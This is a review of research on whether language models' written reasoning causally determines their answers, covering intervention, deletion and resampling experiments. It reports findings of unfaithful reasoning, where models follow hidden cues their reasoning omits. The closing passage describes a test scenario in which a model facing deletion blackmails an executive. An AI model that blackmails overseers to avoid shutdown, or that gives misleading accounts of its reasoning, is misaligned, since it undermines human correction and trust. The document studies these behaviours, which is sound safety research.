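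In the theory, x is the full sequence of earlier events. Math notes that a coarser yes-or-no record of those events could leave a back-door path open, meaning a connection between cause and effect through a common cause. The first word in the example above creates such a path. To save computation, the program usually conditions on only a tenth of the sequence or 20 events, whichever is longer. Math concedes that this might break the method's assumptions for long sequences.

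The estimate can only be as good as the model's predictions. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts what comes next, and even a perfect model has some because the process is partly random. The excess above that minimum is ε. With enough simulated histories, the error in the estimate Î is at most

|Î − I| ≤ 2Φ(√(ε/2)), where Φ(δ) = δ ln 2 + (1 + δ) h(δ/(1 + δ)),

and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. The bound shrinks to zero as the model improves.

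At realistic values of ε, however, the theorem guarantees very little. The main simulations had ε = 0.05, which gives a bound of about 1.14 nats, but a yes-or-no variable has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty. Math derives a tighter version for rare events, which puts the noise floor at 0.053 nats for an event with a probability of one in a thousand. No cause could exceed that floor, because the total uncertainty about such an event is only about 0.008 nats. The simulations used a threshold of 0.00003 nats, far below both figures, so the theorem does not explain their results, though they are evidence that the method works on those data.

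This difficulty does not arise when an investigator scores a language model's transcript with the same weights and sampler settings that produced it, because the predictive distribution is then exactly right and ε is zero. This is an advantage over using the method on cars, where the model can only approximate the process that generates the fault codes. If a different model scores the transcript, ε is positive again.

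### Effects at a distance

An event can influence a later one through the events in between. To isolate the direct effect, seq2cause replaces the intermediate events with random ones, usually drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. It averages the predictions over several replacements, with and without the candidate cause:

P(E_t | do(M ~ uniform), x) ≈ average of P(E_t | m, x) over random draws m.

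Here M is the set of intermediate events and E_t is the later event. Two to four draws were generally enough in the simulations.

Replacing the text between an early step and the answer is an intervention. With a car, the intervention is only simulated, because the program changes the input to a predictive model, not the car. But a language model is itself the predictive model, so replacing the text is an actual experiment on the system under study.

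Random replacement also works poorly for reasoning, because it would mostly test how the model handles gibberish. Suppose we keep the line 6 + 1 = 7 from the sum and replace all the later lines with random tokens. The model may then fail to produce 1167737 whatever the first line contains, and that line will seem to have no direct effect.

For outcomes that come at the end, such as a breakdown, seq2cause measures how much an event changes the forecast of the outcome, given what came before the event, without randomising anything. The final answer to a question resembles such an outcome, so this version would be easier to apply to a chain of thought (CoT). But because later steps can also change, it would measure a step's total effect on the answer and couldn't separate the direct effect from the effect through later steps.

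### Adding up evidence from many sequences

To build a graph for a whole collection, Math uses minimum description length, which favours the graph that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For each place where event type u precedes event type v, the program computes

ln [P(v | current causes and u) / P(v | current causes)]

and adds up the results. It draws u → v if the total exceeds the cost of describing one more arrow, which is about 13.8 nats with 1,000 event types.

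A small bias in the predictions can make this rule add a false arrow, because the penalty for an arrow is fixed while the total error grows with the number of places. A bias of 0.001 nats per place adds up to 50 nats over 50,000 places, which is enough to exceed the penalty. Math therefore raises the threshold by an amount that depends on ε and on how often the pair occurs.

The table gives the results in per cent. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, recall is the share of true links that the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

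| Data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, single sequences | 89.7 | Not reported | 91.3 |
| Simulated, 50,000 sequences, no error correction | 4.2 | 99.7 | 8.0 |
| Simulated, 50,000 sequences, with error correction | 81.5 | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| Vehicle logs, single sequences | 58.2 | 35.5 | 46.1 |
| Vehicle logs, 50,000 sequences | 68.6 | 48.0 | 56.8 |

Without the correction, the program found almost every true link but also reported many false ones. The correction made most of the reported links correct but caused the program to miss nearly half of the true ones. The choice of test also made a large difference. On single simulated sequences, a method that used the same predictive model but compared probabilities instead of mutual information reached an F1 of only 69.2.

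The simulated data came from a nonlinear SCM with 1,000 event types. To define the true links, Math intervened on that SCM and checked whether the distribution of later events changed. The vehicle logs had 29,100 types of fault code and 474 types of failure, and experts had annotated the causes, in some cases only partly. Five established algorithms failed to finish within three days, so the only score available for comparison on the vehicle logs is an F1 of 25.8, from a simple measure of how often events occur together.

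None of these data are chains of thought. A fault code has a fairly stable meaning, whereas the role of a token such as "3" depends on the line it appears in. The results show that a next-event model can support causal discovery with a large vocabulary, but not how often it would find the right links between reasoning steps.

### Reading structure from attention

Other methods use the network's internal computations. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, attention computes a set of weights and takes a weighted average of the tokens' representations. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, treat these weights as part of a linear Gaussian SCM.

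If the inputs to the last attention layer behave like independent noise, the covariance of its outputs is WWᵀ, where W is the matrix of attention weights and Wᵀ is its transpose. An SCM in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise has a covariance of the same form. The method therefore uses WWᵀ to compute partial correlations, which are the correlations between two tokens' representations that remain after accounting for others. It treats a partial correlation of zero as a conditional independence, and a standard algorithm builds a graph from the results. This requires only one text because the covariance comes from the attention weights rather than from repeated samples.

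Rohekar and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, by looking for the words that made it classify film reviews as positive or negative. A set of words counted as an explanation only if masking it changed the classification, so the check was an intervention. For reviews of 60 tokens, the method's explanations averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 for a search based directly on attention weights. The researchers also applied the method to film recommendations.

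Models that generate text attend only to earlier tokens, so token order supplies the causal order. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build the causal graph one token at a time. The paper tests the idea with random sequences of legal moves on models trained to predict moves in Othello and chess. The models were more likely to continue with a legal move when the independence tests showed a clear structure. Turning off the attention heads (parallel parts of the layer) with the least clear structure did less damage than turning off those with the clearest.

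These results suggest that attention contains information about the rules of the game. They don't establish that each arrow is correct, and Rohekar and colleagues place their method at the level of association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. The last layer may also be a poor record of influence, because earlier layers have already mixed information from many tokens. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) found that raw attention scores revealed little about causal structure in deep transformers but were much more accurate in a model with one layer. Wang and colleagues didn't test the partial correlations, which may do better.

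### Reading structure from gradients

Wang and colleagues use gradients instead. They train a transformer to predict the next values of several time series and ask how sensitive the prediction is to each past value x. Their theorem says that x is a direct cause of the next value y exactly when

H = E[(∂ ln p(y | past) / ∂x)²]

is greater than zero. If a small change in x never alters the distribution of y while the other past values stay fixed, then x is not a direct cause. The theorem assumes that causes act with a delay, that the recorded past is long enough to include them and that the causal faithfulness assumption holds.

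In simulations with 10 to 50 variables, the method generally matched or beat established algorithms and improved with more data. Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the change in the prediction. These changes correlated strongly with the gradient-based scores, especially in linear systems. The team approximated H using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to its inputs.

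The theorem does not apply directly to tokens. It allows the predicted variable to be a category, but it requires past values to be continuous, and no token lies partway between "3" and "5". A network represents each token as a vector, so we can compute a gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step away from the vector for "3" usually leads to a point that represents no token. The discrete equivalent is to replace "3" with "5" and compare the probabilities, which is again the difference P(a | q, r) − P(a | q, r′).

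Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, use probabilities for a different purpose, to infer which of two sequences of events, X or Y, causes the other. They compute P(X) × P(Y | X) and P(Y) × P(X | Y) with a language model, and choose the direction with the better score. To stop the model from relying on what the symbols mean, they average over random encodings of the events as tokens. The two products would be equal if they came from a single joint distribution, so the method works only if the model scores the two orders differently. It also assumes that one sequence directly causes the other, whereas with reasoning and answers we know the direction but not whether there is a link.

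### What the methods assume about hidden causes

The log of easy and hard questions, in which the reasoning (R) had no effect on the answer (A), is a useful test. An investigator could delete the questions and keep only R and A.

seq2cause assumes that there are no hidden common causes. In this log, R and A share about 0.065 nats, far above the threshold in the simulations, so the method would wrongly report R → A. Math did test how it copes with incomplete data. Precision stayed above 80 per cent with random noise in 40 per cent of the context, and the results held up when fewer than 20 per cent of time steps were missing. But neither test involves something like difficulty, which affects a whole sequence without ever appearing in it.

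The gradient theorem allows hidden causes unless they connect the predicted variable to past values that aren't among its causes. Difficulty makes this connection, so even if we replaced R and A with continuous measures of quality, the theorem's condition would fail and the method would produce the same false arrow. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added hidden variables, but recovered substantially when they passed the graph to a second algorithm designed for hidden causes.

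The algorithm that Rohekar and colleagues use allows for hidden common causes. It outputs a partial ancestral graph, which can mark the end of an arrow as undetermined. Given only R and A, and that R comes first, it could report that either R causes A or something else causes both. That avoids the false conclusion but does not establish whether R causes A.

If the investigator conditions on the full text of the question, difficulty can't confound the analysis of the model's own output. Whatever makes a question hard for a fixed model is a property of that text, so conditioning on the text holds difficulty constant without anyone having to define or measure it.

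### The effect of a wording and the effect of an idea

The derivation identifies the effect of an exact text. But people who ask whether a model used its reasoning usually care about a step's content, such as the claim that the tens digits add up to 3. The model could write this as "2 + 1 = 3", "two and one make three" or in many other ways, and each wording has its own P(a | q, r).

Let C be the idea expressed, with c as one possible value. To define the effect of C, we have to say how often each wording would appear if we set it:

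P(a | do(C = c)) = Σ_r P(a | q, r) × π(r | c).

The network supplies the first factor, but the investigator has to choose the weights π. One option is to weight each text by how often the model writes it when expressing c. The sum is then the observed probability P(a | q, c). In the example with "Clearly" and "Hmm", this gives 66 per cent right answers for a correct step and 47 per cent for a faulty one, even though the step has no effect. If we use the same network probabilities but choose weights that keep each first word at its usual frequency, we get 60 per cent for both.

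In a real transcript, it is much less obvious which features should stay the same. Correct steps may be longer, more confident or more likely to follow other correct steps. An investigator has to decide which of these features belong to the idea of correctness and which are part of its context, and knowing the exact probabilities doesn't answer that question.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) makes a similar decision inside the network. It divides a hidden representation into a part that carries a concept and a part that carries the rest. Setting the concept removes the preceding text's influence on it, which closes the back-door path. But the formula depends on treating the two parts as statistically independent, which the paper acknowledges is a choice.

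Estimates of what would have happened in a particular run also depend on the model's original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model originally wrote, so they favour repeating the same word even if another would express the same idea better in the changed text.

Changing only "3" to "5" in the tens line comes closer to isolating the idea. The network can compute the exact probability of 1167737 after the edited text. But the model might write that text so rarely that it never appears in a log, in which case someone has to insert it.

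## The case for intervening on the reasoning text

The network can give the probability of an answer after any text, but a researcher has to choose the text. Transcripts collected without intervention may contain only one reasoning text per prompt, which leaves nothing to compare. Bao and colleagues, for example, ran their models at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most probable token. Each prompt then produces the same reasoning (R) and the same answer (A) every time, so repeated runs would not show how a different R would have affected A.

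Agreement between the reasoning and the answer doesn't show that the model used the reasoning either. A model may write the right digits for 625126 + 542611 and then the right total even if it computed the total separately. We can only tell whether it used the written digits by changing one and checking whether the total changes.

Disagreement between the working and the answer is more informative. In one GPT-3.5 transcript for this sum, the working adds 5 and 6 in the hundreds place, where the digits should be 1 and 6, and gives 1 as the digit to write down. But the answer, 1163737, has the correct 7 in the hundreds place, so that digit almost certainly did not come from the working. Bao and colleagues found wrong working followed by a right answer in 64.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's six-digit sums. On the school word problems of GSM8K, however, a manual check of 200 transcripts found no mismatches,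 so the researchers had to intervene to learn whether the model used its reasoning there.

Two papers from 2023 established methods that later work follows. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) planted cues in prompts and found that models followed them while writing reasoning that did not mention them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) changed the reasoning itself by adding mistakes, rewording it or cutting it short, then checked whether the answer changed.

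### A graph for each model and task

Bao and colleagues combined the two kinds of experiment to assign a causal graph to each model on each task. They tested the arrow from reasoning to answer by keeping the instruction fixed and replacing the model's reasoning with either correct reasoning or a corrupted version. For mathematical problems, they corrupted the reasoning by replacing numbers with random digits. They tested the arrow from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and either rewording the instruction (for instance, asking the model to solve the problem as a chef or a detective) or adding a hint favouring a wrong answer.

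They judged each change with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the edit makes no difference to accuracy, b and c should be about equal. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above about 6.6 is significant at the 1 per cent level, the threshold in these experiments. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent on 500 questions of each type. A dagger marks a significant change.

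| Reasoning and instruction | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning | 78.2 | 45.4 | 74.2 |
| Correct reasoning | 76.8 | 63.8† | 100† |
| Corrupted reasoning | 76.4 | 0† | 1.8† |
| Own reasoning, reworded instruction | 53.2† | 48.8 | 74.2 |
| Own reasoning, wrong hint | 22.8† | 41.2 | 74.6 |
| Correct reasoning, wrong hint | 19.8† | 48.8† | 100 |

Daggers in the last row mark changes relative to correct reasoning without a hint. From these results, the method assigned GPT-3.5 a chain on GSM8K, a common cause on addition and full connection on multiplication. For multiplication, the last row is the only evidence for the arrow from instruction to answer. Across four models and six tasks, the method produced four chains, five common causes, ten full connections and five cases in which neither arrow was significant.

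The addition result has some independent support. GPT-3.5 got 96.2 per cent of the six-digit sums right when told to answer directly, so it did not need the working, but only 67.4 per cent when told to work step by step. The two prompts differ in other ways, so the working may not have caused the drop. Still, the experiment compared one set of digits with another, so it can't rule out that writing any working affects the answer.

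### Thinking and explicit steps

Many newer models write a long passage of thinking, then a shorter set of explicit steps, then the answer. Fu and colleagues treat the thinking and the steps as separate variables and randomise part of each in turn. Randomising the steps lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy far more than randomising the thinking. On addition, its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 27.8 per cent with randomised steps, but only to 99.4 per cent with randomised thinking. On multiplication, it fell from 99.0 to 65.2 per cent with randomised steps and to 98.8 per cent with randomised thinking.

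The thinking could still have been useful, because the experiment kept the explicit steps fixed while it changed the thinking, and so measured only the direct effect. If the model finds the answer in its thinking and copies it into the steps, the copy survives the edit and the model can still read it. To measure the total effect, an investigator would have to change the thinking and let the model write new steps.

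Fu and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models rely on their reasoning in the right way. RLVR rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. Two models trained partly or mainly with RLVR, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had the chain on five of six tasks. Three distilled models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had it on three. In the team's own training run, a small Qwen model went from having the chain on one task to having it on four.

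In that run, however, the number of chains rose without the model relying more on its reasoning. The average effect of corrupting the reasoning, as a share of the largest possible effect, fell from 61.2 to 58.7 per cent. The effect of the wrong hint also fell, from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent, which was enough to remove the arrow from instruction to answer on three tasks. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, a fall from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent changed the result from full connection to a chain. Yet on FOLIO, another logic test, a larger effect of 3.8 per cent had counted as no arrow even before training, probably in part because FOLIO has 204 questions and the LogiQA sample has 600. The training seems to have made the model less sensitive to misleading hints, which is useful but different from making it rely more on its reasoning.

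Other evidence suggests the opposite. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. They counted a model as faithful on a problem only if its reasoning and answer were coherent with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Twelve open models failed this standard in 49.7 per cent of cases. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, sometimes made models less faithful even when accuracy did not fall. Most failures were in coherence, which Fu and colleagues did not use to draw their graphs. RLVR could therefore weaken the influence of hints and still make the written argument less coherent.

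### What a missing effect can mean

All these graphs depend on treating a non-significant change in accuracy as a missing arrow. Corrupting GPT-3.5's working on addition lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine sums out of 500. If nine answers had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic would have been 81/9 = 9, which is significant. The actual result was not significant, so some wrong answers must have become right, and by this formula at least thirteen answers changed in all. Others may have gone from one wrong total to another, which would not affect accuracy. The test found no clear net effect on accuracy, but R → A exists if changing the reasoning changes any answer.

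The scoring rules also affect which type a model is assigned. With eight worked examples in the prompt, corrupting GPT-3.5's reasoning on addition raised its accuracy by a significant 4.6 points. Bao and colleagues count this as an effect and call the model fully connected on that task. Fu and colleagues set all increases to zero and list the same model and task under isolation, with neither arrow. GPT-4 on GSM8K also changes type between the two papers. Corrupted reasoning had no significant effect on it, but correct reasoning did, and only Bao and colleagues used correct reasoning.

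A different corruption might also have produced a different graph. Bao and colleagues tried negating a third of the statements at the beginning, middle or end of the reasoning, and used the changes near the end because only those had a significant effect. They also tried swapping names and reordering steps, but the model usually ignored the altered text and started a new line of reasoning. They rejected these edits because they wanted the model to keep depending on the text it was given. If the question is whether the model depends on the text at all, selecting edits this way makes finding an arrow more likely.

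A model that starts again after its reasoning is altered may have read the altered text and found the mistake. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step written by an agent based on GPT-4o. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, but it gave almost the same final answer as before. In 30 audited traces, the answer stayed essentially the same about 77 per cent of the time. Khanzadeh takes this as proof that the reasoning is theatre, yet also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual view. The sample is small, but any test that alters the reasoning has the same problem, because an agent can respond to a false premise by correcting it and still give the same answer.

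An error planted in the reasoning pushes the model towards a wrong answer but also prompts a correction. If the text after the edit can change, these two effects can cancel even when we intervene, as they can in observational data. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a model counts as unfaithful if it finds the error, explains it and keeps its original conclusion. An investigator therefore has to read what the model wrote after the edit as well as its answer.

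### Testing one step at a time

To test which individual steps matter, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, split a model's visible response into sentences, deleted one sentence at a time, and asked for the answer again. They define necessity as the share of deletions that change the answer. On GSM8K, it was 8.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6-R. It was only 1.4 per cent for Kimi-K2.5, even though that model solved 96 per cent of these problems when it reasoned first and 2 per cent when told to answer directly. Kimi-K2.5 evidently needed to write something, but deleting any one sentence rarely changed its answer.

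Redundancy could explain this, because a later sentence often repeats the result of an earlier one. Basu and Chakraborty accept that redundant steps will look unnecessary, but argue that this cannot explain the lowest scores. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1 per cent, and they say redundancy could produce that score only if there were at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But two would be enough, because if either of two sentences is sufficient for the answer, deleting one leaves the other in place and the measured necessity is zero.

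One of their own experiments shows how much the results depend on the material. They wrote artificial reviews with either a single clue to the verdict or conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models with low necessity on ordinary tasks, deleting a sentence changed between 3 and 18 per cent of answers when there was one clue, and between 28 and 35 per cent when the clues conflicted.

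Like Fu's team, Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning with making models use their steps, but their evidence for this is weak. Their main example is OpenAI's o4-mini, with a necessity of 88.3 per cent on film reviews. When the researchers gave it the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time, so many replies may have contained no verdict that the scoring program could find. Such problems can greatly change the necessity score. One correction to the program reduced Claude's necessity on a news classification task from 73 to 3.5 per cent. The other two examples, R1-32B and R1-70B, are distilled models. Fu and colleagues found that the 32B model had no more chains than an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base.

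Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with redundancy by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers slightly altered. Let s be the step and C the earlier steps, with s′ and C′ as the altered versions, and let a* be the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. For a fixed question, the score is

½ [ |P(a* | C, s) − P(a* | C, s′)| + |P(a* | C′, s) − P(a* | C′, s′)| ].

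Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of a* from 98 to 97 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 70 to 10 per cent when they are wrong. Deleting one sentence at a time would probably make this step look useless, but its score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. The researchers also add a phrase that makes the model answer immediately after the step, so that it cannot write a correction first.

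Many steps still had almost no effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 per cent of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues then deleted low-scoring steps together, which tests better for redundancy because one step can't make up for the loss of another if both are gone. For Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need some of the text once it has written it. It does not show that the model could have skipped those steps, because the test makes the model answer immediately and so doesn't measure any influence a step had on what the model wrote next.

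### Edits with a predicted answer

A fall in accuracy shows that an edit affected the answer, but the edit might only have confused the model. An investigator can learn more by working out in advance what the answer should be if the model follows the edited text. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 models on four tasks. In each task, the model fills in an intermediate structure, such as a marking scheme, and a fixed rule then determines the final decision from it.

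In CRUXEval, one of the tasks, the model predicts what a short computer program will return. Before giving the output, it writes a line-by-line trace of the program's variables. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains a 4 and the output is 8. A model will answer 8 whether it uses the trace or ignores it and works from the program. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, a model that uses the trace will answer 10, while one that works from the program will still answer 8.

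Somov and colleagues measured how often the decision matched the model's own structure, and how often it matched both before and after that structure was edited. The table gives their CRUXEval results in per cent. The last column divides the second figure by the first to show how often a model followed the edited trace when its original answer had matched its own trace.

| Model | Match before the edit | Match before and after | Share that followed the edit |
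|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26 | 13 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 22 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66 | 24 | 36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 16 | 22 |

The largest Qwen model was the least likely of the five models to follow an edit to its trace, although its undisturbed runs alone would suggest that it relied on its trace the most. A capable model can trace the program correctly and also work out the output directly, in which case the trace and the answer will agree. The Qwen model's consistency may therefore reflect skill at both tasks, with its answer depending little on its trace.

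The same model did much better on RiceChem, where it marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and adds up the points. It was consistent before the edit in 83 per cent of cases, and both before and after the edit in 70 per cent. Without the list, the models gave the right grade only 27 per cent of the time on average, so they had less of an alternative to using it.

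Part of the gap may instead come from models accepting the edited list but adding up the points incorrectly. Somov and colleagues therefore had eight models pass the structure to an external tool that computed the decision, and in most cases the gap between the two measures fell below three percentage points. They conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation. But the tool also removes the opportunity to take a shortcut, because the model only has to copy the structure. On CRUXEval, the researchers themselves attribute the failures to models bypassing the trace. Telling models to trust the edited structure over everything else had mixed results. For Qwen3 8B, the share of consistent cases rose from 52 to 63 per cent on RiceChem but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on a fact-checking task.

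If models were mainly repairing planted mistakes, they should follow corrections more readily than errors. Somov and colleagues generally found the reverse, which counts against self-repair as the whole explanation. However, the comparison is imperfect because the corrections were probably on harder questions. The researchers introduced errors where the model's structure had been right and made corrections where it had been wrong.

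Models follow edits much more often when they can't easily reach an answer without using the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used made-up names linked by facts in the prompt, so a model had to look up two to six facts in sequence. They replaced the name in one stated step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The prompt contained facts that led from the new name to a different final answer. Qwen3-4B gave that answer after 88.2 per cent of 873 edits, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so after 67.6 per cent. A model that was merely confused by the edit would rarely produce the predicted name. They used only runs that were correct before the edit, 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller, so the figures cover only questions that each model could already solve.

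They argue that even 88.2 per cent overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps, because activation patching, which replaces the internal activations at the same step, produced the predicted answer only 76.9 per cent of the time in the larger model. Whether 88.2 per cent is too high depends on the question. Setting R means changing the text, and the 88.2 per cent figure measures the effect of that change directly. Patching leaves the original name in the text and in the layers below the patch, so the model may still use it.

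Neither figure is enough to determine how the model uses the reasoning it would normally write, because a swapped name or a random digit is an off-policy edit, and the model may react to it unusually. Some researchers therefore have the model write the alternatives itself.

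## The case for resampling reasoning from the model itself

Suppose a model adding 625126 and 542611 has written out the ones place. An investigator can cut the transcript there, let the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the final sums with those from another 100 runs that keep the original tens line. All 200 runs share the question and the earlier text, so neither can confound the comparison.

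A log with enough runs that share an opening would give the same result as resampling, but long transcripts almost never start with the same one by chance, so the investigator has to generate those runs.

### Comparing answers with and without a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues developed this method in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They took ten problems from MATH and, for each, one correct and one incorrect solution by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For every sentence S in these 20 traces, they generated 100 rollouts, which are complete continuations through to a final answer. Each rollout starts with a newly sampled sentence T in place of S. The rollouts for the next sentence keep S, so they serve as the comparison group. The importance of S is

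D( P(answer | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ P(answer | S) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To decide whether T differs in meaning, a separate program turns each sentence into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. A similarity below 0.8, the median in the data, counts as different.

In one problem, the model must find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and a leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts with the correct answer rises sharply. In one resampled alternative to that sentence, the model writes the first digit as 0110 and goes on to a wrong answer. In another, it again proposes converting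 to decimal and reaches the right one. The filter is meant to exclude alternatives like the second, which repeat the original sentence's idea.

An older test makes the model answer immediately after each sentence. Bogdan and colleagues found that this test misses the importance of sentence 13, because a plan to convert the number helps little until the model has carried it out. Resampling gives the model time to carry out the plan before it answers.

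Across the 20 traces, sentences that planned or expressed doubt were more important than those that calculated or recalled facts. This ranking may depend on the task. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 invented court cases where the verdict varied between runs. They also found a few sentences with large effects, but these mostly recalled facts of the case. The project took five days, so the difference is suggestive at best.

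KL divergence also has no direction. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out that it can't distinguish a step towards an answer from a step away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They measure what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

advantage = P(a | earlier text, step) − P(a | earlier text),

where a is usually the answer that the model originally gave.

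### Total effects and necessary steps

Because the model rewrites everything after the cut, resampling measures a sentence's total effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which applies resampling to the actions of AI agents, suggests isolating the direct effect by using the same random numbers in both branches, but concedes that this is hard once the texts diverge.

The comparison group also matters. Shah compares resampled runs with a single observed failure. An irrelevant early step can appear to matter in this comparison, because rerunning the agent from that step also reruns the later step that decided the outcome. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which resampling still significantly changes the outcome. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem because the model regenerates the later text in both of their groups.

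A step can be necessary and still have almost no measured effect. Suppose the model writes 2 + 1 = 3 in the tens place in 98 per cent of runs, and then gets the total right 95 per cent of the time. In the other 2 per cent, it writes a wrong digit and gets the total right only 15 per cent of the time. Having the right digit raises accuracy by 80 percentage points. But if we cut just before that line and resample, accuracy is

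0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 15 = 93.4 per cent,

so the advantage is only 1.6 points. The model nearly always writes the same line again.

Du and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a strong model evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer wherever its reasoning is cut and resampled. Each intermediate result is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have produced it anyway. Measuring advantage is a sensible way to find the points where a run could have gone differently, but it can't show that an arrow is missing, because the model may depend completely on a line that it always writes.

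Filtering for different meanings is meant to estimate the 80-point difference instead. But only about two of 100 rollouts would contain a different tens line, and the estimate would depend entirely on those two. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different alternatives. Having so few is a practical failure of positivity, the requirement that each value of the cause has a nonzero probability.

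Sentences late in the reasoning often predict the answer without having much effect on it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model deciding which job applicants to interview. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect on the answer because the earlier text had already determined both.

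Two steps can also matter only in combination. Suppose an agent's run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when resampled. In the observed run, both went wrong. Resampling from step 1 reruns both steps and lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 9 per cent. Resampling from step 2 lowers it to 30 per cent. The two reductions add up to 161 percentage points, although rerunning both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91.

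Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed at their observed values. Fixing either step first raises the chance of failure from 9 to 30 per cent, and then fixing the other raises it to 100. Each step therefore gets the average of 21 and 70, which is 45.5 percentage points. In a simulation of this kind, Shah's program recovered about 44 and 45. With real reasoning, though, the calculation sometimes keeps a later step after changing an earlier one, which can create text the model would never write.

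### Attention and reading as substitutes

Attention weights take much less computation to obtain than resampling results, but they only weakly predict which sentences affect later reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and scored each sentence by how much attention it received from later text through those heads. They compared this score with the sentence's average effect on later sentences under resampling. The mean rank correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in ranks. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

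In the court cases, JeaniceK and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between average attention to a sentence and its importance for the verdict. The model mostly attended to recent sentences, whatever their importance. Random error in the resampling estimates weakens such correlations, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Still, neither result supports using attention in place of an experiment.

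Reading the text isn't a reliable substitute either. One geometry solution studied by Du and colleagues contains two passages, in almost the same words, about a possible mistake. The one about the problem setup made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the one about the coordinates of point A raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered. On problems similar to the training data, the best score was a ninth of the maximum that noise in the resampling estimates allows. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 per cent when it was right. Part of the difference may come from solutions in which the model makes up a wrong answer at the end, because that step is easy to spot.

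### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy resampling with off-policy edits in a fictional scenario. The model acts as an email assistant and learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some runs, it blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from either another model or the same model in a different context. For on-policy resampling, the model wrote many possible next sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

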